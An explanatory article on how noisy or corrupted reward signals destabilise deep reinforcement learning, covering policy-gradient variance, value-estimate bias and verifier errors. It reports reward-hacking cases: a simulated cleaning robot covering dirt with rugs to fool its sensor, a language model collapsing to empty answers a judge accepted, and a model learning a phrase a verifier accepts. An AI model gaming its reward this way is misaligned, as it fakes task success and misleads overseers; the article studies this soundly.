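# Reward noise in deep reinforcement learning: why noisy or corrupted reward channels destabilise training

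## How a reward signal trains an agent, and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After it acts, the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that learns is a neural network with many layers. Researchers use the method to train simulated robots, players of video games and, more recently, large language models. The method depends on correct rewards, but rewards are often wrong because sensors misread, test suites miss bugs, and human and machine judges make mistakes. These errors are commonly called "reward noise". The name is a little misleading because it suggests that the errors average out, when only some do and others train the agent to do the wrong task.

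### States, actions and returns

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) places a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of which hold dirt and one of which holds a disposal bin. The *state* is the robot's current situation, which consists of what each cell contains, where the robot stands, and whether it is carrying dirt. Its six *actions* are moving in each of four directions, vacuuming (which picks dirt up, or drops it if the robot stands on the bin), and covering dirt with a rug. Training changes the robot's *policy*, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot works in *episodes* of 40 steps, after which the grid resets. Tasks that never reset are called *continuing* tasks.

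An action can pay off long after the agent takes it, so the agent has to maximise a sum of rewards and not just the next one. That sum is the *return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Osei set it to 0.95, so a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.60. The *value* of a state is the average return the agent can expect from there, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. An error that does not change the average therefore does not change which policy is best.

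### Two families of learning rule

Reinforcement learning methods differ in what the agent learns, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this to sort them. In policy-based methods the network outputs the action probabilities directly, and training nudges its parameters $\theta$ towards higher expected return. The direction of that nudge is the *policy gradient*. The oldest version, REINFORCE, estimates it from experience:

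$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more likely. The return $G_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, scaled by a step size $\alpha$ that the engineer chooses. A large return makes the action much more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a negative return reverses the direction, making the action less likely. Averaged over many episodes, these steps point toward higher expected return, but each is estimated from a single stretch of experience, and the estimates vary widely even when every reward is correct.

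Most modern variants replace the raw return with an *advantage*, which is how much better the action did than a reference level. Subtracting a reference level that does not depend on the action leaves the average direction of the policy update unchanged and can greatly reduce the scatter around it. Two variants appear very often in work on reward noise.

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares the new policy's probability for an action with the old policy's, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. This limits how far one batch of bad rewards can move the policy, though it does nothing to correct the rewards.
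- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question from a language model and scores each against the others. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its advantage is $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where the mean and standard deviation come from the group.

GRPO is the algorithm usually used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a *verifier* sets the reward by marking each answer right or wrong, either by comparing it with an answer key or by running it against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. If the verifier accepts only one answer in a group of eight, GRPO reinforces that answer more than two and a half times as strongly as it would reinforce each of four accepted answers.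 On a hard question, where the model rarely succeeds, the only accepted answer may well be one the verifier accepted by mistake.

Value-based methods take a more roundabout route. The network learns $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the best-known rule of this family, corrects the estimate after every step:

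$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

The first two terms in the brackets add up to the *temporal-difference target*, which is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value it currently assigns to the best next action. The rule therefore corrects one estimate partly by using another. Osei's robot learns this way, with a neural network (a deep Q-network) computing the estimates.

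A wrong reward affects the two rules differently. In REINFORCE, it is part of the number that multiplies the step, so it makes the step too long, too short or backwards. In Q-learning, it enters the target for one state and then spreads to the targets of the states that lead to it. Many systems, including PPO, can have both problems because they train a value estimate as the reference level for the policy.

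### The reward channel

In a real system, something has to compute the reward, though textbooks usually treat it as given by the environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that some sensor or circuit has to keep score even in a board game. The *reward channel* is everything between the agent's actions and the number it trains on. That number is the *observed reward*. The *true reward* is the one the designers intended, which may never be available during training.

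Osei deliberately made the observed reward different from the true reward. The true reward counts units of dirt delivered to the bin. The observed reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells it doesn't detect as dirty, including those where a rug covers the dirt. The same sensor can illustrate three quite different ways an observed reward can be wrong.

With **zero-mean noise**, the sensor reads a little high or a little low at random, so the observed reward is $r + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ averages to zero. This noise doesn't change the expected return of any policy, so the best policy stays the same. But the agent needs more samples to average the noise out, and it takes a hundred independent readings to cut the random spread tenfold. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used zero-mean noise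 drawn from a bell curve to model noisy sensors on robots.

The error has to average zero for each action in each state, not just across all of them. If a sensor reads half a unit high on carpet and half a unit low on tile, its error averages zero over a flat that is half carpeted, but the robot still gets more reward for staying on the carpet.

**A constant bias or a rescaling.** Now suppose the sensor adds the same amount $c$ to every reading and multiplies the true reward by a positive number $k$. In a continuing task the observed return is

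$$\tilde G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (c + k\,r_t) = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} + k\,G$$

with $\gamma$ below 1. Every policy gets the same constant added and the same positive factor, so whichever policy was best before is best now. A negative $k$ would turn the ranking upside down.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour scores best if episodes vary in length. If the episode ends once the room is clean, and the sensor adds one point per step, the robot stops collecting those points when it finishes, so it may score higher by leaving a speck of dirt on the floor. Osei's episodes all last 40 steps, so a constant would change nothing there.

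Random errors often rescale the average reward as well. In another experiment, Romoff and colleagues replaced the reward, with some probability, with a random number between −1 and 1. These random numbers average to zero, so replacing 40 per cent of the rewards shrinks the average reward to 60 per cent of its true size and adds a lot of scatter.

Changing the rewards can make learning harder even when the best policy stays the same. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states in a loop, where one step has a reward of 3 and the other two have a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences of about one or two points show which state is better, and the network has to learn them on top of an offset of 100. Small errors in learning that offset can be larger than the differences.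 Naik and colleagues found that standard methods learned much worse after all the rewards were shifted by a constant, and that subtracting a running average of the rewards removed the problem. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports average gains of about 9 to 158 per cent on simulated robot tasks from a refined version of this subtraction. GRPO has a version of the same protection because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's spread.

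Some reward errors are systematic and depend on what the agent does. The sensor that can't tell a clean cell from a covered one reads "clean" every time dirt is under a rug, so averaging more readings doesn't remove the error. Before training any agent, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that always covered dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor, the maximum, but earned a true reward of zero. The policy that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 on the sensor and earned a true reward of 3.6 out of 4. The observed reward therefore gives the agent no incentive to carry dirt to the bin instead of covering it.

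The trained agent delivered no dirt either. After 500 episodes of learning from the sensor, Osei's deep Q-network laid two rugs, reaching a sensor reading of 23 and a true reward of 0. This is partly because covering dirt is easier to discover than delivering it. Covering takes one action that a robot exploring at random will soon try, while delivery requires it to reach the dirt, pick it up, reach the bin and drop it. Osei trained on a single layout, so the experiment shows that this can happen but gives little idea of how often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already raised the same worry, describing a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes.

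Some systematic errors cause only limited harm. Suppose the robot's sensor can't see under the sofa and always reports that patch as clean. The robot will never learn to clean there, but the loss is confined to that patch. If the robot can sweep dirt from the rest of the room under the sofa, the blind spot becomes an *exploitable error*, meaning one that favours the agent and that the agent can trigger often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour. Theoretical work on corrupt reward Markov decision processes studies observed rewards that differ systematically from the true ones.

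### Right-or-wrong rewards

When the reward is a verdict, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the errors come in two sorts. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that earns the reward, and a *false negative* is a right answer that doesn't. Write $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ for the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one earns $1-\rho^-$. The gap between them is *Youden's J*:

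$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one no better than chance, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, a right answer earns 0.8 on average, a wrong one earns 0.1, and $J$ is 0.7. Gupta and Joshi write the expected observed reward as $\rho^+ + J r^*$, where $\rho^+$ is the false positive rate and $r^*$ is the true reward. As with the biased dirt sensor, this rescales the true reward and adds a constant, so the better answer still earns more on average as long as $J$ is positive. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) injected errors into the rewards for programming tasks and found the boundary at $J = 0$, as the formula predicts.

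The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Real verifiers can violate this assumption. For example, a verifier might make only one kind of mistake, accepting every wrong answer that opens with a certain phrase. If 1 per cent of the model's wrong answers open that way, $J$ is 0.99 and the verifier appears almost perfect. Once training has taught the model to open every answer with the phrase, the same verifier accepts everything and $J$ falls to 0.

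### Other randomness, and what "unstable" means

Two other kinds of randomness can look like reward noise. With random *dynamics*, the same action can lead to different places, for example because the robot's wheels slip. The reward is still correct for the outcome, and a good policy should take the randomness into account. With noisy *observations*, such as blurred images from the camera that feeds the policy, the robot chooses its actions using poor information, but the reward can still be correct. With reward noise, the robot may see well and act well and still get the wrong reward. All three make returns vary more, so variation in the returns doesn't identify the cause. A faulty camera can cause both noisy observations and reward noise if it is used both to steer the robot and to compute its reward.

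A reward can be random and still correct, like the payout from a slot machine. Romoff and colleagues therefore distinguish *stochastic* rewards, which vary from one try to the next, from *corrupted* rewards, which don't match the true reward. A reward can be both stochastic and corrupted.

When practitioners call training unstable, they usually mean one of three things. The first is that the learning curve, a plot of performance against training time, may be jagged, with gains that vanish and return. The second is that results may differ widely between *random seeds*, the numbers that determine the network's initial weights and every chance event in the run, so that identical code succeeds on one seed and fails on another. The third is late *collapse*, in which true performance climbs for a while and then falls. A *plateau* is milder, with true performance stalling below the level that clean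 rewards would have reached. Collapse is easy to miss because engineers normally plot the observed reward, and Osei's robot would have looked nearly perfect on such a plot.

Whether training collapses can depend on the random seed. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model trained on mathematics problems against an automated judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly to giving empty answers, which the judge accepted, and this behaviour became fixed within about 170 training steps. If a set-up fails half the time, an experimenter who runs only three seeds has a one in eight chance of seeing no failures.

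## Theory: how zero-mean reward noise inflates the variance of policy gradients

Zero-mean reward noise does not change which policy is best, but training estimates each update from a limited number of episodes, and the noise makes those estimates vary more around the true gradient. For REINFORCE, a short calculation gives the added variance.

### Deriving the extra variance

Take an episode of $T$ steps without discounting. At each step the reward channel delivers $\hat r_t = r_t + \varepsilon_t$. The errors $\varepsilon_t$ average to zero, have variance $\sigma^2$, and depend neither on the agent's behaviour nor on each other. REINFORCE multiplies the *score* of each action, $w_t = \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, by the *reward-to-go*, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, and adds up the products:

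$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \sum_{u=t}^{T} r_u \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \sum_{u=t}^{T} \varepsilon_u$$

The first term is the estimate that correct rewards would have produced. The second term, $\delta$, is noise. If we hold the agent's behaviour fixed, each error $\varepsilon_u$ averages to zero, and so does $\delta$. The noisy estimate therefore has the same mean as the clean one, which makes it *unbiased*.

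For the variance, it helps to group the terms of $\delta$ by error instead of by action. The error at step $u$ multiplies the score of every action up to that step:

$$\delta = \sum_{u=1}^{T} \varepsilon_u \,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_u)$$

The errors are independent, so their contributions to the variance add up. (The gradient is a vector, and its variance here means the variances of its components added together.) Each error contributes $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the vector in brackets. A score averages to zero over the policy's own choice of action, because making one action likelier makes the others less likely by the same total amount. Scores from different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the squared length of their sum is, on average, the sum of their squared lengths. The score at step $t$ appears once for each error from step $t$ to the end, which is $T-t+1$ times:

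$$\text{extra variance} = \sigma^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_t \rVert^2$$

If the average squared score is $S^2$ at every step, this comes to $\sigma^2 S^2\, T(T+1)/2$, which grows roughly with the square of the episode length. An episode of 10 steps gives $55\,\sigma^2 S^2$ and one of 100 steps gives $5{,}050\,\sigma^2 S^2$. Averaging over $K$ independent episodes divides the variance by $K$, so the longer task needs about 92 times as many episodes to reduce the noise to the same level. The true gradient may also be larger in a longer task, which would partly offset the added noise.

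The extra variance grows more slowly in two common cases. When a single noisy reward arrives at the end of the episode, as when a verifier grades a language model's finished answer, each score is multiplied by only one error, so the extra variance grows in proportion to $T$. Discounting has a similar effect because an error $k$ steps after an action is weighted by $\gamma^k$ in that action's reward-to-go, so distant errors add little variance.

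Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved a version of this result for discounted rewards. Their subject is agents that practise on simulated episodes and take their rewards from a learned model, but the theorem applies to REINFORCE generally. It puts the extra variance at no more than

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, T\, W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $W^2$ is the expected value of the largest squared score in an episode. This is a safe ceiling and a loose one, because the proof allows for all the scores pointing in the same direction. Using the fact that they are uncorrelated replaces $(1-\gamma)^2$ with $1-\gamma^2$. At a discount factor of 0.99, that makes the ceiling 199 times lower.

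A baseline, the reference level subtracted from a return to give an advantage, doesn't reduce this extra variance. It predicts the return from the state the agent is in before it acts, so subtracting a good baseline removes the variation that comes from some states leading to higher returns than others. The reward errors arrive after the action and are independent of the state, so no function of the state can predict them, and subtracting $b(s_t)$ leaves every $\varepsilon_u$ in place. Roberts and Tedrake (2008), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found that the best baseline in their setting is the expected cost still to come, but even that baseline leaves the extra variance unchanged.

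An engineer can only shrink the noise term by changing the rewards, for example by averaging several readings, or by replacing most of the future rewards with a value estimate, which has its own errors.

### A two-armed bandit

A *bandit* is the smallest reinforcement learning problem, with one decision followed by a reward and no later states. Suppose the good arm always gives a reward of 1 and the bad arm always gives 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and picks the good arm with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ it picks each arm half the time, so the score is $+0.5$ for the good arm and $-0.5$ for the bad one.

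With a baseline of 0.5, pulling the good arm gives a gradient estimate of $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$, and pulling the bad arm gives $-0.5 \times (0 - 0.5) = 0.25$. Both equal the true gradient, so the estimate has no sampling variance.

If the rewards also carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2, the score halves that noise, so each estimate is 0.25 plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is negative whenever the error falls below $-0.25$, so a learner that updates after every pull moves away from the good arm on about 40 per cent of updates. Averaging 64 pulls cuts the standard deviation to 0.125. The true gradient is then two standard deviations above zero, and only about 2 per cent of updates go the wrong way.

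### Signal and noise

In the bandit, the size of the scatter matters relative to the true gradient. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of its estimate. It is $0.25^2/1$, or one sixteenth, for a single noisy pull and 4 for 64 pulls. Roberts and Tedrake derived this ratio for an algorithm that learns by randomly perturbing its parameters, and found that it predicted long-run learning performance well.

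Rewards can be perfectly correct and still act as noise for a particular decision. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, built simulated tasks to study this. In one of them the agent first has five seconds in a two-room maze, where it can look for a coloured square. It then spends 30 seconds collecting apples in another room. Finally it faces four coloured squares, and earns 10 points for choosing the one it could have seen in the maze and 1 point for choosing any other. The apples have nothing to do with the square, but they are part of the return that follows every action in the maze. For those early actions, Hung and colleagues derived

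$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \text{true gradient} \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(\text{apple reward}) \times C + V_0}$$

where $C$ is the variance of the summed scores in the maze and $V_0$ is the gradient variance the task would have without apples. The first term in the denominator has the same form as the noise term above, a reward variance multiplied by squared scores. Once the apple variance is large, doubling it halves the ratio.

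In the main version of the task, each apple was worth 5 points and the number of apples varied at random, which gave the apple reward a variance of 630 (a standard deviation of about 25 points). Finding the square was worth at most 9 points, and none of the standard agents learned to look for it. When the apples were worth nothing but still appeared and vanished as before, agents with discount factors close to 1 did learn, so the delay alone did not prevent learning. Apples worth 1 point each slowed learning but did not prevent it. Changing the value of the apples changes their average reward as well as its variance, so Hung and colleagues also ran a version that held the average fixed. Each apple gave either a larger reward or nothing, and performance collapsed as the variance rose.

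Stronger discounting would have reduced the variance from the apple rewards, but it would also have almost erased the reward the agent was supposed to learn from. The apple phase lasts 450 time steps, so a discount factor of 0.96 shrinks a reward that comes after it to about a hundred-millionth of its size, while 0.998 keeps about 40 per cent. Hung and colleagues avoided this problem with an algorithm that uses the agent's memory to credit the early actions directly with the value of the last phase. Averaging over $S$ episodes multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $S$, but they point out that for any given $S$, a large enough reward variance will still overwhelm the signal.

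Language-model training has a related problem when the rewards hardly vary. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained language models as agents on puzzles, navigation and other tasks, sampling several attempts at each prompt. They showed that the gradient a prompt contributes through its rewards obeys

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C \sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

Here $\text{Var}(R \mid x)$ is the variance of the rewards across attempts at prompt $x$, and $C$ depends on the size of the scores. If all the attempts earn nearly the same reward, the model can learn almost nothing from the prompt. The other terms in the training objective, which keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied, remain as strong as before and come to dominate the update.

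Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting the prompts for a box-pushing puzzle into four groups by reward variance and training a separate model on each. The models trained on the two high-variance groups had success rates of 21.1 and 19.5 per cent, compared with 10.7 and 11.0 per cent for the two low-variance groups. In a separate comparison, keeping only the prompts with the most reward variance at each step raised the best success rate from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent.

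The bound only limits how large the gradient can be, so higher reward variance isn't good in itself. Noise raises the bound without increasing the true gradient. In the clean bandit, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5 and $C$ is 0.5, so the upper bound is 0.25, which equals the true gradient. With the noise added, the standard deviation is about 2.06 and the bound rises to 1.03, while the true gradient is still 0.25. A filter that selects high-variance prompts can't distinguish variance caused by noise from variance caused by real differences in reward.

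Wang and colleagues saw the filter fail in this way on a navigation task with slippery ground. It clearly helped when the randomness of movements was 0 to 50 per cent, but its advantage disappeared at 80 to 100 per cent. The experiment randomised the dynamics, not the rewards, but noisy rewards should cause the same failure. GRPO has a further problem because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which amplifies even small errors when the attempts are otherwise equally good.

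### Precise labels or plentiful ones

People who pay for reward labels can often choose between a few careful ones and many careless ones. Timor and colleagues use their theorem to compare the two. Suppose labelling one episode costs $c$ and leaves noise of variance $\sigma^2(c)$. A budget $B$ then buys $K = B/c$ episodes. Substituting this into the bound shows that the noise term is proportional to

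$$c \times \sigma^2(c)$$

so the best price is the one that makes this product smallest. If a label costs 1 and has variance 4, the product is 4. A label that costs 10 and has variance 1 gives 10, so the cheap labels win even though they are much noisier. If the expensive label had a variance of 0.1, its product would be 1 and it would win.

More generally, precision is worth paying for when the variance falls faster than the price rises. If some noise remains at any price because the raters are judging something inherently uncertain, the cheapest labels are best. Timor and colleagues also consider a variance that falls linearly to zero at some finite price. In that case, perfect labels and very cheap ones are both good choices, and labels at half the price of a perfect one are the worst.

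Averaging the scores of several independent raters leaves the product of cost and reward-noise variance unchanged. Four raters, for example, cost four times as much as one and cut the variance to a quarter. But this product excludes the variance that REINFORCE estimates have from one episode to the next even with perfect rewards, which additional episodes also reduce. This favours one rater per episode and more episodes, as long as the episodes themselves cost little.

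Episodes are often expensive, because a robot has to run each one or a large model has to generate each answer. If an episode costs $d$ to produce, the noise term is proportional to $(c+d)\,\sigma^2(c)$ instead. With $d = 5$, this product is $6 \times 4 = 24$ for the cheap label in the first comparison and $15 \times 1 = 15$ for the expensive one, so the expensive label now has the smaller noise term. Timor and colleagues tested other parts of their theory numerically but not this trade-off, so its only support is mathematical.

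All of this assumes that the cheap labels are right on average. If they are not, for example because careless raters all prefer longer answers, the expected squared error of the gradient has a second part, the squared length of the gradient of the bias. Timor and colleagues show that running more episodes does not reduce this part.

### Why the noise gets worse near the optimum

Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found that training often becomes less stable as the policy improves. They study the *noise-to-signal ratio*, the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio, and calculate it exactly for simple control problems in which the agent has to drive a system towards zero. The policy samples its actions from a normal distribution, and training adjusts both the mean and the spread.

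As learning proceeds, the best width $s$ for the policy's action distribution shrinks to zero, because random variation in the actions only does harm once the agent has learned what to do. The typical score of an action is of size $1/s$, so scores grow as the policy becomes more precise. The returns that multiply these scores do not shrink to compensate, because they still depend on the system's starting state. The variance of the gradient estimate therefore grows like $1/s^2$ while the true gradient does not grow, so the noise-to-signal ratio rises without limit.

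The bandit has the same property. With reward noise of variance $\sigma^2$, its noise-to-signal ratio is $\sigma^2/(p(1-p))$. For $\sigma = 2$, the ratio is 16 at $p = 0.5$ and about 84 at $p = 0.95$. The formula is symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$, so the ratio is also about 84 when the policy picks the good arm only 5 per cent of the time.

Han and Yang's results hold even if every reward is correct. One remedy is a perfect baseline, which can cancel the part of the return that depends on the starting state and so keep the variance bounded as the policy narrows. Han and Yang note that the variance can still grow without bound if the baseline has any error that doesn't shrink with the policy's width. Reward noise makes the problem worse because it leaves an error of this kind even when the baseline is perfect.

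They also tracked the ratio for neural-network policies on a pendulum and two simulated walking robots, where they had to estimate it from samples. On the pendulum, the ratio rose as the policy approached its best performance. On all three tasks, the ratio and performance fluctuated together, which fits the theory but doesn't show which caused the other.

Gradient variance alone is a poor guide to how fast an agent will learn. In *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator*, Preiss, Arnold and colleagues (2019) ran REINFORCE on a similar control problem and varied the exploration, the randomness that the policy adds to its actions. More exploration led to faster learning even where it increased the variance of the gradient. They attribute this to exploration changing the optimisation problem as well as the variance. The worst runs combined very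 little exploration with a lot of randomness in the environment, and their results differed widely between random seeds.

### From variance to instability

A noisy gradient does no harm until the agent takes a step along it, and the harm depends on the step size $\alpha$. Let $J$ be the expected return and $L$ an upper limit on how sharply its slope changes as the parameters move. A standard result in optimisation puts the expected improvement from one step at no less than

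$$\alpha \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} L \alpha^2 \left( \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 + \text{Var}(\hat g) \right)$$

The gain grows with $\alpha$ and the possible loss with $\alpha^2$. Writing NSR for the noise-to-signal ratio, the step is sure to help on average if

$$\alpha < \frac{2}{L\,(1 + \text{NSR})}$$

In the noisy bandit the ratio is 16, so the largest step with this guarantee is 17 times smaller than in the clean one. With 64 pulls per update the ratio drops to 0.25, and the step needs to be only 1.25 times smaller. The formula may also explain why a run can go well for a long time and then collapse. Engineers usually choose a step size that works early in training, and the ratio then rises until that step size is too large.

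Large steps can also commit the policy to an action that was merely lucky. In the bandit example, a single update after one pull, with a deliberately large step size of 4, would raise the probability of the good arm from 50 to 73 per cent if there were no noise. With noise, that probability ends up above 95 per cent in about 31 per cent of runs and below 5 per cent in about 16 per cent. The runs differ only in their random seed.

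The unlucky runs recover slowly. When the probability of pulling the good arm is 5 per cent, the policy rarely pulls it, and when it pulls the bad arm the score is so small that the update barely moves the parameter. The true gradient has fallen from 0.25 to 0.0475. Even if the noise stopped and the agent followed the exact gradient, it would need eight more steps to return to even odds. About 4 per cent of runs start from a probability of 0.25 per cent or less, and those need more than a hundred steps. The noise hasn't changed the objective, since the true gradient always points towards the good arm. But a training run has a fixed budget, and a policy that needs far more data than the budget allows looks, in practice, like one that has converged on the bad arm.

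PPO's clipping limits this kind of damage. If the band allows a 20 per cent change, one bad batch can lower the probability of choosing the good arm from 50 to roughly 40 per cent, and later batches can correct it. But clipping also shortens the correct steps. If nearly every step reaches the edge of the band and 40 per cent of them go the wrong way, the policy advances by only about one step for every five it takes.

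Clipping the rewards themselves is riskier because errors that average to zero before clipping may not do so afterwards. Suppose a sensor adds 9 to one reading in ten and subtracts 1 from the rest, and the engineer clips every reading to between −1 and 1. An action worth 1 then produces clipped readings of 1 and 0 that average 0.1, so it looks worse than an action worth 0.5 that the sensor reads correctly. The proof that zero-mean noise is harmless on average assumes that the update is proportional to the reward, which is no longer true after clipping.

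A larger batch reduces the noise in each update without this side effect, though the agent has to collect more experience per update. Taking many small steps instead of one large one has much the same effect, because the errors cancel over successive updates. Han and Yang tested larger batches on a control problem small enough for them to calculate the exact gradient. The policy was close to the optimum when one inaccurate step sharply narrowed its range of actions. That increased the noise-to-signal ratio, the following steps became even less accurate, and the policy collapsed. With a larger batch it collapsed later, and with the exact gradient it did not collapse.

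A bonus for keeping the actions varied can help prevent the narrowing, since it sets a target above zero for the policy's width. Han and Yang warn that noisy updates can still push the width far enough below that target to make the gradient estimates unreliable.

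## Theory: how reward noise distorts learned value estimates

Replacing most of the future rewards with a value estimate makes a policy gradient less noisy, but the agent must learn that estimate from the same noisy rewards. Q-learning relies entirely on such estimates. Even if the reward errors average to zero, the estimates keep fluctuating, and taking the maximum over actions in the Q-learning target makes them too high on average.

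### A running average that never settles

Take an action that ends the episode, so that its target is just the observed reward $r + \varepsilon$. The Q-learning update becomes

$$Q \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q + \alpha\,(r + \varepsilon)$$

This is a running average in which the newest reward has weight $\alpha$ and the weight of each older one shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha$ at every update. If the estimate has variance $V$ before an update, it has variance $(1-\alpha)^2 V + \alpha^2\sigma^2$ afterwards. In the long run the two are equal, which gives

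$$V = \frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{2-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.46 however long training runs, the same as for an average of 19 rewards. A step size of 0.01 would reduce it to 0.14, but the estimate would take about ten times as long to respond when the policy changes.

Updating one estimate from another, called *bootstrapping*, carries these errors back to earlier states. Suppose an earlier state always leads to this one and has no reward of its own, so its estimate is a running average of $\gamma Q$. Because $Q$ changes slowly, an estimate that is too high at one update is usually still too high at the next. This second round of averaging therefore removes much less of the errors' variance than the 95 per cent or so it would remove if they were independent at each update. If every state updates once per step, about half of the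 variance remains one step back, and just under a third remains three steps back (before discounting). Noisy rewards in one place can therefore disturb the estimates for states whose own rewards are exact.

Shrinking the step size over time removes the fluctuation. With $\alpha = 1/n$ at the $n$th update, the estimate is the average of all the rewards so far, and its standard deviation falls to 0.2 after 100 updates and 0.02 after 10,000. *Tabular* Q-learning, which stores each estimate separately in a lookup table, converges to the right values under certain conditions. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the learner can correct any starting error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, and the noise must have finite variance. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADDQ* that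 convergence often becomes visible only after millions of updates.

Engineers often keep the step size $\alpha$ constant because, according to *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024), this is simpler and converges faster. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* that the estimates of tabular Q-learning then keep fluctuating, with a mean squared error of order $\alpha$. The average estimate can also be wrong, by an amount of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ if several actions tie for best in a state that the agent can reach from elsewhere, and by far less if the best action is unique.

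### Why the best-looking action looks too good

When actions are equally good, errors in their estimated values push the target upward on average, because the target uses the highest estimate. For example, if two actions are equally good, each estimate might be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently and with equal probability. Both are too low a quarter of the time, which makes the maximum 1 too low. The rest of the time, the maximum is 1 too high. It is therefore 0.5 too high on average, even though each estimate is right on average. This is called *maximisation bias*, and it resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

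The bias grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the standard deviation of 0.46 found above, and all actions are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.26 with two actions, 0.7 with ten, and 1.15 with a hundred.

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt used simulated roulette to show how large the bias can become. The player can place one of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away with nothing. Each bet leads back to the same state, so every bet's target includes the maximum over all these noisy estimates. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. The estimates were stored in a lookup table, so the error came entirely from the random payouts. Those payouts were genuine rewards, but zero-mean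 errors in a reward channel would have the same effect.

This experiment used step sizes of $1/n$, which satisfy the conditions for convergence. But when a state bootstraps from itself, an error shared by all its action values shrinks only as $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$. At van Hasselt's discount factor of 0.95, more than half of an early error remains after 100,000 updates. Larger steps of $1/n^{0.8}$ would leave about a tenth of it, but Q-learning still valued the bets at about $9.60 with those steps.

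If every action looked too good by the same amount, the agent would still choose correctly. The harm comes from uneven bias, which Döring and colleagues illustrate with an agent that first goes left or right and then picks from the actions on that side. Suppose the left side has one action that always pays 0.2, and the right side has ten that pay −0.2 on average, with noise of standard deviation 2. After 25 tries of each action on the right, the best of them appears to pay about 0.42, so the agent tends to go right. It needs about 60 tries of each before the left side looks better on average. For $k$ equally good actions tried $N$ times each, Döring and colleagues proved that the bias passed back to the first decision is at least about

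$$0.68\,\gamma\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{N}}$$

Cutting the bias tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many samples.

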